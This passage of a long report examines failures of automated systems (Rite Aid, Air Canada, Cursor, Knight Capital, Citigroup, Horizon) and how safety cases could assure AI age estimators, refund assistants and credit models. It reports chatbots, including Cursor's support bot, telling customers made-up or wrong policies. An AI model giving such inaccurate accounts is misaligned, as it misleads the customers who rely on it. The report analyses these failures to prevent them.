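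A short trial, in which staff in a few Rite Aid stores recorded whether each of the first 200 alerts was correct without approaching the people flagged, would have revealed the problem. Ordinary software could also have caught the worst errors, since nobody can be in New York and Los Angeles on the same afternoon. Suspending any watchlist entry after alerts in two distant cities would have stopped most of those 900 alerts. The New Zealand supermarkets that later tried face matching avoided this fault by not sharing watchlists between stores.

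### Air Canada's chatbot

Air Canada's website had a chatbot that answered customers' questions. It couldn't issue a refund, so a designer might have considered it low-risk.

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt used Air Canada's chatbot while looking for a flight. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. According to the law firm Lerners, the words "bereavement fares" linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets without opening the page, and the airline refused him the discount.

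The claim that the chatbot's answers matched the airline's policy was false. Air Canada argued that Moffatt should have followed the link. According to Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada’s remarkable denial of liability*, the tribunal also understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online, rejected both arguments in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or from a chatbot. As Business Law Today summarises it, customers don't have to check one part of a site against another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and it awarded C$650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline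 ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). Interest and fees brought the total to about C$812. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault, and the UK consumer regulator has since taken the same view of AI agents.

The loss came from what Air Canada's chatbot wrote, so a guard on payments would not have prevented it. The airline needed a list of common policy questions, each in several wordings, and someone to compare the chatbot's answers with the policy pages whenever either changed. Even 50 questions about refunds would probably have included one about bereavement fares. A chatbot that displayed the relevant paragraph of the policy instead of composing an answer would have been safer still.

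The damages were trivial for an airline, but they covered only one customer. If 10,000 people had received the same advice and claimed the same amount, Air Canada would have owed C$6.5 million. Nobody has published how many people received it. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the case isn't evidence about language models in particular. Moffatt used the chatbot in the month that OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so it may well have run on older technology.

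### Two recent language-model cases

The company behind Cursor, a code editor sold by subscription, had a similar problem in April 2025, and this time a language model was certainly involved. Customers found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. Some emailed support, and an AI system named "Sam" sent a reply citing a made-up policy that a subscription covered only one device. Customers complained on public forums and some cancelled before Michael Truell, one of the founders, wrote on Reddit that no such policy existed. The company suspected that a change to how it handled login sessions had caused the logouts.

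No regulator investigated, so the company's own statements are the main record. The company refunded the customer who raised the matter and began labelling AI replies to support emails. Labels tell customers that they are dealing with an AI but don't prevent false replies. A better check would have required any statement about policy to quote a passage from the published terms, with ordinary software confirming that the passage exists. The bot's reply would have failed this check because the rule it stated didn't exist. The email would then have gone to a person, who might also have noticed that many customers were reporting the same fault.

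That check wouldn't have helped the consumer lender whose identity-checking agents kept applying an outdated policy, because the agents could have quoted the old policy accurately. The lender needed a test case whose correct answer changed under the new policy.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of a fault in its order router. The router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the stock exchanges until it had filled the original order. It worked without human approval and had no automatic limit on the total it could trade.

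Knight had been installing new code on the router's eight servers in the preceding days, but a technician missed one, and nobody checked the work. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using years earlier, and the new orders carried a signal that switched it on. The function was originally able to stop trading when a customer's order was complete. Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that engineers later moved the part that counted completed shares and never retested what remained. As a result, the server kept sending orders after customers' orders were complete.

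The *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* from the SEC, the US markets regulator, reports that Knight's router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while handling 212 small orders from retail customers. When the router stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed about $3.15 billion of others it had sold without owning, according to the part of the order that Courthouse News quotes.

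Knight had wrongly assumed that all eight servers ran the same software and that the old function could no longer run. Before trading began that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed those emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. The first attempt at a repair made things worse, because engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function there too. Going back to the previous version is also a common fallback for AI components, and a firm should test it before relying on it.

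The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls that address mistaken orders, duplicate orders, and orders above preset credit and capital limits (WilmerHale, *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*). The rule had been in effect for about a year when Knight incurred its losses. Knight paid $12 million, less than 3 percent of those losses, to settle the first case the SEC brought under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings.

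A simple guard would have contained the fault. The router should never trade more shares for a customer than the customer ordered, and a separate program could have compared the two numbers. Knight's own check of this kind was inside the router, so a change to the router disabled it.

Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account that received the unexplained trades, but it hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions grew to $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a connected limit could have taken effect within about a second.

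### Citigroup

In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading business wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value. This created an order for $444 billion. The business had hard limits, but they applied to parts of an order rather than the whole.

The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* describes two kinds of control in the order system. A trader couldn't override a hard block but could dismiss a soft block and continue. The mistyped order produced 711 alerts in a single pop-up window, 65 of them for hard blocks. The window showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader could dismiss the soft blocks without scrolling down.

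According to the FCA, the controls stopped $255 billion of the mistaken basket, or 57 percent, and let the other $189 billion through to a trading algorithm. The percentage could mislead, because the $189 billion was still more than 3,000 times what the trader had meant to sell. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order.

The claim that these controls would stop an obviously mistaken order failed. The FCA found that Citigroup had no hard block that could reject the whole basket and that its real-time monitoring was too slow to escalate the alerts, according to The Independent's *Regulators fine Citigroup after £1.1bn of equities sold in ‘fat-finger’ error*. Foot Anstey's *Enforcement Watch* reports that the FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33,880,000, a total of £61,646,200. Citigroup didn't dispute the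 findings, and settling reduced the fines by 30 percent from about £88 million.

A hard limit on the total value of a basket would have stopped the order, even if Citigroup had set it as high as $5 billion. A one-line warning that the order was worth $444 billion, with a box in which the trader had to retype the amount, would have been harder to dismiss than 711 lines about individual shares. Staff who approve an AI component's proposals in batches face the same problem as this trader.

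Citigroup escaped a far larger loss partly because the algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the rest of the day. The algorithm had sold less than 1 percent of the $189 billion when the trader cancelled the order. Knight's router had no such delay. A deliberate delay gives people time to notice mistakes, including those that no rule covers. A shop could similarly hold automated refunds for an hour before paying them, with little inconvenience to customers.

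### Horizon

The Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its British branches in 1999. Horizon recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. The Post Office required subpostmasters, the mostly self-employed people who ran the branches, to make good any shortfall, and it prosecuted many of them itself.

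Horizon contained faults that could make accounts show shortfalls when no money was missing. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from the system, according to the Law Gazette. Many went to prison or lost their homes.

The Post Office maintained that Horizon was reliable and that nobody could alter a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In 2019 the High Court found that the early versions were not reliable and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch records remotely. Parliament quashed hundreds of subpostmasters' convictions in 2024. The first volume of the public inquiry's report, published in July 2025, concluded that Post Office bosses should have known about the faults but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’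 Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). A year later, the inquiry's chairman wrote that the other five volumes were some months away (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*).

A system that is right nearly all the time can still cause this much harm. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts every week, and the software creates a false shortfall once in every 10,000 balances. It would then create about 62 false shortfalls a year, and the courts convicted an average of about 56 subpostmasters a year. Evidence that Horizon usually worked couldn't show that a particular subpostmaster had stolen anything. The Post Office needed to know how many of the reported shortfalls were real, and could have investigated that by having independent accountants trace a random sample back to the original transactions. It could also have searched Fujitsu's records of known faults before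 each prosecution.

### The presumption that computers work

English courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) puts this simply as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise.

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 previously barred prosecutors from using a computer record unless they could show that the computer had been working properly. The Post Office was among those who objected that sound prosecutions might fail on technicalities. The Law Commission recommended repeal in 1997, and the repeal took effect in 2000.

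Prosecutors still have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. But under the presumption that the software worked, they don't have to prove that it did until the defence produces some evidence that it didn't. A subpostmaster with only a screen and a printed balance could hardly do that, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the fault records that contained the evidence.

How much the presumption contributed is debatable. The journalist Nick Wallis, who has covered the scandal for years, knows of no subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted it, according to Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*. Section 69 might not have saved many defendants if Post Office witnesses had sworn that Horizon was working. The failure to disclose known faults was probably more damaging, but the presumption made that failure easier because nobody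 routinely had to produce the records.

Reform has been slow. The ministry asked for evidence in January 2025. In early 2026, members of the House of Lords tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill, first by proposing to restore section 69. In March, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed a milder version, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Her version would have had courts accept computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the proposal after the minister offered to use court rules instead.

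The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of having to establish in every case that a computer worked (*1 May 2026 minutes*, 2026). That is a fair objection to restoring section 69, since so much evidence now comes from computers. It is weaker against Chakrabarti's version, which would have required proof only where there was a reasonable challenge. Lord Arbuthnot told the Lords that France, Germany and India have stricter rules than England and that their criminal courts still function.

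The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved draft amendments on hearsay for ministers to discuss with the peers. Its *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes the amendments' purpose as encouraging compliance with existing statutory conditions. The next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly took effect on 5 October and left the part on hearsay unchanged. The presumption remained in place, and court rules may not be able to remove it because it comes from common law.

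AI components make the presumption harder to defend. An age estimator or a face matcher can run as its developers intended and still get a person's age or identity wrong, so showing that it was "operating correctly" does little to show that its result was right. In the same debate, Baroness Kidron asked how someone could contest a computer's mistake without proper access to the system that made it (Parallel Parliament). A shop or lender can address this without waiting for Parliament by giving people the record of their case, the software version, the known faults and the measured error rate before accusing them based on an automated result.

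### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who bore most of the harm | How long the problem lasted | Missing check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rite Aid | Shoppers | About eight years | A count of false alerts |
| Air Canada | A customer | Unknown | Comparison of answers with the policy |
| Cursor | Customers, then the company | Unknown | A published source for each policy statement |
| Knight Capital | The company | 45 minutes | A separate limit on total trades |
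| Citigroup | The company and other investors | Minutes | A hard limit on the whole basket |
| Horizon | Subpostmasters | More than 15 years | Independent tracing of shortfalls |

The two trading firms discovered their mistakes quickly because they were losing their own money. Rite Aid and the Post Office could carry on for years because the errors harmed other people, who had little power to make anyone listen. A firm should therefore look hardest for the mistakes that cost it nothing, such as wrongly refused refunds. It will notice overpayments to customers much sooner because they show up in its accounts.

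In most of these cases, the firm had a check. Rite Aid's staff saw each alert, Knight had a position limit and Citigroup had hundreds of warnings. The checks failed because they could not stop the action, covered the wrong quantity or relied on a person who had no good way to disagree.

These cases don't show how often such systems fail. If 1,000 retailers used chatbots and three made the news for misleading customers, the other 997 chatbots may have misled nobody, or they may all have misled customers who gave up. Moffatt, whose case did become public, had a screenshot and spent more than a year pursuing a few hundred dollars. To estimate a failure rate, researchers would need to know the number of conversations and check a random sample of them, including those that nobody complained about.

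The selection is also skewed towards failures that were large, illegal or easy to explain. A missing safeguard did not necessarily cause the failure. Other trading firms in 2012 may well have installed software without a second person checking it, and most of them had no disaster. Without knowing how many did so, nobody can calculate how much the missing check increased the risk.

Known failures make good test cases. A bank can enter a $444 billion order into a test copy of its system and see whether anything stops it. A shop can leave one server running last month's software, or ask its chatbot about a policy that doesn't exist, and record what happens.

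## How the evidence combines into a safety case

A safety case is the argument that the evidence justifies letting software approve alcohol sales in a particular store. Laboratory error rates, a trial report and a supplier's certificate support that argument but do not replace it. The example here is an age estimator at a supermarket self-checkout, with a legal age of 18 and a threshold of 28. The law in England and Wales still bars age estimation for alcohol sales, so a British retailer would write this case to ask ministers for a pilot.

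### The claim and the staff baseline

The top claim might read: "At this store's self-checkouts, an under-18 who tries to buy alcohol is no more likely to succeed with the age estimator than when staff did all the checking."

With a comparison to staff, the retailer doesn't have to define an acceptable rate of under-age sales, which nobody has set, but it does need a measured rate for staff. Habli and colleagues describe a satellite system for detecting wildfires whose engineers required it to raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averaged 52 a month.

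British retailers have only rough equivalents. The audit firm Serve Legal sends 18- and 19-year-olds into shops to see whether staff promptly ask for ID. Convenience Store (2025) reported a pass rate of 79 percent for the firm's alcohol audits that year, so staff failed to ask promptly on about one visit in five. Convenience Store also published undated Serve Legal figures of 78 percent for supermarkets and 82 percent for convenience stores. The nearest figure for buyers who are actually under age comes from American tobacco inspections. Prevention Insights' *Tobacco product sales to underage Hoosiers hit 12-year low in 2025* (2026) gives a violation rate of 10.5 percent for shops in Indiana.

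The table sets these beside NIST's results for Yoti's July 2025 algorithm on immigration-office photographs.

| Buyers | Staff miss | Estimator misses at 25 | Estimator misses at 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 and 19 | 21% (UK alcohol audits) | 12% | 4% |
| Under age | 10.5% (Indiana tobacco inspections) | 7% of 17-year-olds | 2% of 17-year-olds |

The estimator looks better in every cell, but a store's camera takes worse pictures than an immigration office's. If the worse pictures tripled the error rate, the estimator would approve about 6 percent of 17-year-olds at a threshold of 28 and 20 percent at 25. The higher threshold leaves some room for a poor camera, but the lower one may not.

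In the British trials, the software sent the buyer to staff in all 50 test purchases. If it had missed 21 percent of young adults, as staff do in the audits, the chance of that result would have been below 1 in 100,000. This is good evidence that the software challenges young adults more reliably than staff do, provided that the tests were independent. The evidence is much weaker if the same few people made all 50 purchases.

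RASG (2023), the retailers' own evaluation, states that compliance was higher than with physical checks, but gives no figure for staff. The Home Office's *Key learning from the trial* (2022) states that the trials did not assess the technology's accuracy.

### Two ways for a child to get through

With the estimator in use, an under-age buyer can succeed in two ways. The machine may approve the sale, or it may call staff, who then approve the sale themselves. If *a* is the share of under-age buyers whom the machine approves and *s* is the share of the rest whom staff approve, the total is

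*a* + (1 − *a*) × *s*.

Suppose that staff working alone let through 10 percent of under-age buyers, and the age estimator approves 2 percent. If staff judge the referred buyers by eye, as before, the total is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10, or 11.8 percent. The estimator makes a fifth as many mistakes as staff but still raises the rate of under-age sales, because each child now has two chances to be approved. For the top claim to hold, staff must miss no more than about 8 percent of the children referred to them.

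Staff should do far better than that if they treat each referral as an instruction to see ID, and the total then falls to little more than 2 percent. "Check ID" is therefore safer wording for the assistant's screen than "Approve sale", and the till could refuse to continue until someone enters the date of birth from the document. RASG does not report how often staff asked for ID after a referral, and the case depends more on that number than on a more precise accuracy figure from NIST.

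### Sub-claims, evidence and gaps

| Sub-claim | Evidence that exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold leaves enough margin | NIST's 2% for 17-year-olds at 28 | Results for this camera and the current software version |
| The estimator works in this store's light and for every group of customers | NIST's results by sex and region of birth; lighting and height problems in the trials | Tests on under-18 volunteers in a copy of the checkout area, with enough people in each group |
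| The fallback works | Staff took over for five weeks during the trials | The share of referred buyers whom staff ask for ID |
| Monitoring would reveal a rise in wrong approvals | The retailers' recommendation of regular checks in the stores | A method that works although the software deletes the photographs |
| Staff can switch the estimator off at once | The retailers' request for a remote switch | A timed test on a busy evening |
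| Under-age buyers succeed no more often than before | Audits of staff and 50 test purchases, in different shops | Both rates from the same stores, with buyers under 18 |

The last gap is the most serious, and shops can't close it alone because an under-18 who buys alcohol commits an offence. RASG therefore advises shops to use only adults in their own tests. The law makes an exception for test purchases that the police or trading standards officers arrange, so a pilot would need their help. If staff alone let through 10 percent of the attempts and the new arrangement let through 2 percent, 200 attempts under each would usually be enough to show the difference, but 50 often would not.

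To monitor the machine, staff could ask for ID in a random one in twenty cases where it has just approved a buyer who looks under 25. This needs no stored photographs. It would annoy some customers, but that is probably acceptable during a pilot.

Digital proof of age could strengthen the fallback. OfDIA confirms that shops may accept it at self-checkouts, so a referred 22-year-old with the right app needn't wait for anyone. But few customers used the app in the trials, so staffing plans shouldn't rely on it yet.

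### The defeaters

*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebuttal is a reason to think that the claim is false, such as a video of a teenager fooling the camera with a photograph. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. One example is that the test buyers were adults, although this weakens the case only slightly because age estimators are less likely to pass younger faces.

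| Reason for doubt | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Staff approve referred buyers by eye | The till demands a date of birth from an ID | Open until someone measures it |
| A buyer holds up an adult's photograph | Attacks with prints and phone screens on the store's own cameras | Open |
| The software passes some groups of girls far more often than boys | Set the threshold by the worst-protected group | Open, for lack of results from this camera |
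| Teenagers hear that the machine is easy to fool and try more often | Repeat the test purchases and track the number of referrals | Open |
| A buyer retries until the estimate is high enough | One attempt, then the till calls staff | Answered, except for buyers who move to another till |
| The camera can't produce an estimate | The till calls staff | Answered |
| The supplier changes the algorithm | The till checks the version and stops using an unknown one | Answered |
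| An adult buys for a child outside | Staff watch for this as before | Accepted, since the estimator doesn't address it |

NIST's report card *daon 001* explains that the agency counts images that yield no estimate separately from wrong estimates. A supplier could therefore have a very low error rate and still send a large share of customers to staff.

With four defeaters open, this case would justify a pilot in a few stores but not a national launch. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone noticed, and whether the firm could recover. A chain that launched nationally might sell to thousands of children before its next round of test purchases. In a pilot of four stores with random ID checks, the harm would be much smaller and the chain would probably discover the mistake within weeks.

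The design meets one public concern, because a person always makes the final decision when the technology suggests a buyer may be under age. *Alcohol licensing age verification consultation results* reports that 68 percent of respondents to the government's consultation thought a person always should.

### AMLAS and the BIG argument

Researchers at the University of York have published the most detailed method for arguing about a machine-learning component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, combine a development process with ready-made patterns of argument. The process has six stages:

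1. Define the component's role in the larger system.
2. Write its safety requirements.
3. Collect the data.
4. Train the model.
5. Verify it.
6. Deploy it.

For the age estimator, the store might require that the machine approve no more than 2 percent of 17-year-olds. In the second stage, the developers turn this into a requirement on the model, such as "for faces between 1.1 and 2 metres from the floor, in anything from dim light to direct sun, no more than 2 percent of 17-year-olds receive an estimate of 28 or over". In the third stage, they have to supply pictures that cover those heights and that light. Someone who had written this requirement before the British trials would probably have noticed that the cameras couldn't capture customers in wheelchairs.

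*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete AMLAS safety case for a component that recognises pedestrians and brakes. AMLAS requires 34 pieces of evidence. A supermarket that buys its estimator can produce the evidence about the component's role and deployment, but only the supplier can document the data and training.

AMLAS covers the model, and the BIG argument places the AMLAS argument inside a larger safety case. That case has an ethical argument at the top, an argument about the whole system below it, and arguments about individual models at the bottom. Models built for one purpose get an AMLAS argument, while general-purpose models get a separate one about their capabilities and safeguards. A component built on a general-purpose model can draw on both.

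The ethical argument concerns whether the benefits and risks fall fairly on everyone affected, and one of its claims is that no group bears only the risks. A store could fully satisfy the top claim about under-age sales even if customers in wheelchairs got none of the faster service, because that claim does not cover fairness. Under the BIG argument, the retailer would have to justify this or move the camera.

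### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, is stricter about logic and allows only five kinds of step. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, substitution replaces a claim with another that implies it, concretion makes a vague claim precise, calculation derives a number, and evidence incorporation attaches a test or record. Each step should normally be deductive, meaning that if the lower claims are true, the higher one must be. Splitting the top claim into "the machine rarely approves children" and "staff rarely approve those it refers" is deductive only with a side-claim that children cannot get through any other way. Writing down this side-claim helps an author spot exceptions, such as a teenager who asks a stranger to stand in front of the camera.

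The method also separates measured results from the claims the safety case needs to support. In the trials, 50 young adults went to staff. The case needs to show that the machine stops children more reliably than staff do, and inferring this from the trial result requires its own justification.

Bloomfield and Rushby then ask how much a piece of evidence should change a sceptic's mind, which depends on how likely that evidence would be if the claim were false. An estimator that performed no better than staff would have been very unlikely to produce fifty clean tests. The trials identified no under-age sales among their 99,800 users, but that result was likely whether or not the claim was true, so it deserves almost no weight.

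Safety case authors keep refuted defeaters on file so that a reviewer with the same doubt can see the answer. Once the argument is finished, they should be unable to think of new information that would change their judgement. Few firms could honestly claim to meet this very high standard for an age estimator, but listing the doubts is useful even to a firm that falls well short.

### Templates for comparisons and updates

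With reusable templates, a firm does not have to write a safety case from scratch. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) included templates for machine-learning sensors, safety monitors, defeaters and changes over time. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) added four patterns after a review of 112 studies. The review found that claims comparing a new system with an older one often lacked a stated threshold or any account of how safe the older system was. No more than a tenth of the studies linked claims to monitoring after launch.

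One safety case pattern applies when a system replaces an existing process and there are no known correct answers to test it against. The author defines the old process, shows that both processes perform the same task under the same conditions, sets in advance how much worse the new process may be, and demonstrates statistically that it stays within that margin.

Lee and colleagues tried this pattern on a government system for scoring tenders, in which GPT-4o replaced one of two human reviewers. On 200 synthetic tenders, pairs of people were inconsistent 3.0 percent of the time, and pairs of one person and the AI 2.8 percent. The margin for counting the AI as no worse was 5 percent. If that means 5 percentage points, the AI could have raised inconsistency to almost 8 percent, well over double the human level, and still have passed. The pattern is sound, but a carelessly chosen margin can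 make the result meaningless. The paper also gives the difference between the two processes as −0.2 percent in one place and 2.8 percent in another. Nor does consistency establish accuracy, since a person and an AI may both favour the longest tender.

Another pattern covers updates, and its top claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe" after a given change. The supporting evidence is a controlled update procedure that allows rollback, a comparison with the previous version, live indicators that stay within preset limits, and a record of who approved the release.

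The comparison in this pattern requires "no statistically significant degradation", which a small test can satisfy too easily. Suppose the old version of a component fails 1 percent of the time and the new one 3 percent. With 300 cases for each, the test would probably find no significant difference. The firm should instead require the upper confidence limit on any worsening to fall below its margin, as the pattern for replacing a process does. It should also compare each new version with both the original and the previous one. Otherwise, five updates that each add half a percentage point of errors could all pass, leaving the component 2.5 points worse than the version the firm first approved.

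### The same approach for a credit model

Because defaults can take a year or more to appear, the safety case for a credit model needs dates for updating its evidence. In the first year, the claim that losses will stay within limits relies on tests with older loans, a cap on total lending, and data on early missed payments. When the first full year of outcomes is available, the lender uses it to replace the older evidence and either renews the claim or withdraws the model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a safety case as a document that lasts from the start of development until decommissioning, which is necessary for a credit model because key evidence arrives only after deployment.

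Fairness is harder, because people disagree about the claim as well as the evidence. Burr and Leslie discuss a team that adjusts a model until its output no longer correlates with a protected characteristic. To conclude from this measurement that the model is fair, the team also needs what Toulmin called a warrant, a statement connecting the evidence to the claim. Here the warrant would be that fairness in this kind of decision requires equal average results. Many people would reject that for lending, and would ask instead whether equally creditworthy applicants get the same answer. If the team writes the warrant down, these critics can at least see which assumption they disagree with.

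Fairness evidence needs the same statistical care as evidence about updates. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) offers a formal test of the hypothesis that a model is fair and a way to find the inputs responsible when it isn't. But a model can pass such a test just because the sample is small. If a lender approves 40 percent of one group and 35 percent of another, with 500 applicants in each, the gap is not statistically significant at the usual level. A better claim is that the gap is no larger than a stated figure.

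Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that opponents write counter-cases when their dispute is about values. Upstart and its monitor could each have written one about how much accuracy a lender should give up for a fairer model. They might still have disagreed, but readers could have seen which claims were about data and which were about investors' interests.

### And for a refund assistant

A refund assistant's safety case rests mostly on the guard and the short list of permitted outputs. The claims about the daily limit and never refusing a customer follow from these, so they still hold when the supplier replaces the language model.

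The rest of the case covers what the guard can't check, such as whether customers deserved their refunds, and it needs statistical tests. These are the only tests the shop has to repeat after each update. The shop would do well to document the two parts separately, because the part about the guard may stay valid for years, while the statistical part may expire every few weeks.

### How far shops and banks use safety cases

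No shop or bank appears to have published a full safety case for an AI component. The public examples come from other fields, such as pedestrian braking and government tenders. *Fair by design* (2024) applies the method to fairness, but its example is clinical decision-support software. Finance has had some contact with this tradition through a 2012 paper for the UK Government Office for Science, in which Bloomfield and Anne Wetherilt looked at computer trading from the perspective of nuclear safety.

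The ICO's *Annexe 5*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, recommends assurance cases as a way to document how an organisation designed and used an AI system. The guidance is advisory and is under review after a change in the law.

The table compares a safety case, element by element, with the two regulatory documents that come nearest to one.

| Part of a safety case | Bank's validation file | AI Act technical documentation |
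|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The model suits its approved purpose | The system meets the Act's requirements |
| Setting | The bank's own product and customers | The provider's intended purpose, for any lender that buys it |
| Argument | The validators' reasoning, usually in prose | Reasons for the choice of performance measures, and little else |
| Evidence | Tests on later loans, comparison with another model, monitoring results | Design, data, test reports |
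| Defeaters | The validators' findings and limits on use | Known limitations and foreseeable risks, as the provider sees them |
| People and other software | Often outside the file | Oversight measures, but not the lender's cut-off score or staff |
| Updates | A new review after a major change | A log of changes and a plan for monitoring after sale |

A bank could turn either document into a safety case with fairly little work by adding a page that states the top claim about customers, links each piece of evidence to it and lists the remaining doubts. Writing that page is likely to expose gaps, such as a validated score with an untested cut-off.

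### Paperwork and confirmation bias

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people who wrote the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. Habli and colleagues cite the review as a warning to firms against adopting safety cases without the habit of questioning behind them.

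A bank whose old scoring model has "always worked" could easily make the same mistake. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them short and proportionate, and have them written by the people who run the equipment. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that authors would start by looking for risks.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objected in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe will find evidence that it is and tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. She would rather have engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby agree about the danger and name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards in assurance. Their remedies are defeaters, counter-cases and eliminative argumentation, in which the author starts from the claim that the system is unsafe and tries to refute it.

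These remedies only partly meet the objection, because an author can still fill a defeater table with doubts that are easy to dismiss, and a manager with a launch date has good reason to want this. It helps more if the person who lists the doubts doesn't report to the person who wants the launch. Banks already have such people in their validation teams. Most shops don't, but a chain could ask the manager of a pilot store and a trading standards officer to write the first list.

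There is also still little evidence that safety cases work. No randomized trial has compared accidents at firms assigned to write a safety case with accidents at other firms.

### Cost and withheld evidence

Yu and colleagues report that the safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. Reviewers of such files tend to check the presentation rather than the argument, which is too hard to find. A shop should not produce a safety case this large for a refund assistant with a £50 limit.

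A safety case doesn't have to be long. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a cut-down version of the method that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre promotes for everyday devices such as home fridges. The age estimator's case above would fit on about five pages, plus the test reports. A chain could write the case once and add a page for each store on lighting, camera height and staffing, and a trade body could do the same for independent shops. For a component that only sorts incoming emails, a paragraph would probably be enough.

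Language models can do some of the reviewing. Yu and colleagues had four models review assurance cases and found them useful assistants, but the models sometimes reported problems that didn't exist or gave advice too general to act on. Those models are now old, and newer ones probably do better. But if a firm uses one model to write the case and a similar model to review it, both may miss the same problems.

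Suppliers often refuse to share the evidence buyers need, saying that their data and methods are trade secrets. ICO suggests that suppliers prepare a portfolio of evidence in advance and keep sensitive material in a repository open only to a limited group of assessors and auditors. This would suit an age estimator well, since one auditor could examine its training data for every supermarket that uses the estimator. Buyers would still have to trust the auditor and know which questions the auditor asked.

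A buyer whose supplier refuses even this should record the refusal as an open defeater. Tests on the buyer's own customers can replace some of the missing evidence, because they measure the model's errors regardless of how the supplier trained it, but they can't show whether the supplier tuned the product to the test photographs. If too much remains open, the buyer can tighten the limits around the component until the case no longer depends on the supplier's unverified claims, or buy a different component.

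### Narrow components and general-purpose AI

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, by Bloomfield and Rushby, is about the most capable general-purpose models, and much of its advice is to treat these models more like components. Bloomfield and Rushby criticise the 2024 interim international report on AI safety for leaving out narrow AI. Firms had begun using general-purpose models for narrow tasks, so Bloomfield and Rushby considered the risks of those tasks part of the same subject.

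Bloomfield and Rushby divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps. In the first five, engineers describe the system's surroundings, state what the system must do, find the hazards, write safety requirements and check that those requirements deal with the hazards. They then specify the system, build and verify it, and assemble the assurance case. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify the software against its requirements. The accidents came from mistakes in earlier steps, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers did not deal properly with the failure of a single sensor.

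Only the firm that deploys a general-purpose model can carry out those first five steps, because the developer doesn't know whether the model will handle refunds or run a chemical plant. A shop that has written down its refund assistant's surroundings, hazards and requirements has done the part that most often goes wrong in aviation, and it can do this with any model.

Less of this applies to an assistant with open-ended tasks, which has no fixed set of inputs, no single existing process to compare it with, and no short list of permitted actions for a guard to enforce. Bloomfield and Rushby also warn that methods for everyday systems don't scale up to critical ones, even if a developer runs the same tests more intensively. A thousand refund conversations without a failure support a claim about refunds, but they are almost no evidence about whether the same model would help someone build a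 weapon, which is the kind of question that most safety cases for frontier models address.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose that developers of general-purpose models examine a range of representative applications in detail, including their hazards, instead of considering only the worst cases. Retail and lending would be reasonable choices because the harms are small enough to permit experiments and frequent enough to measure.
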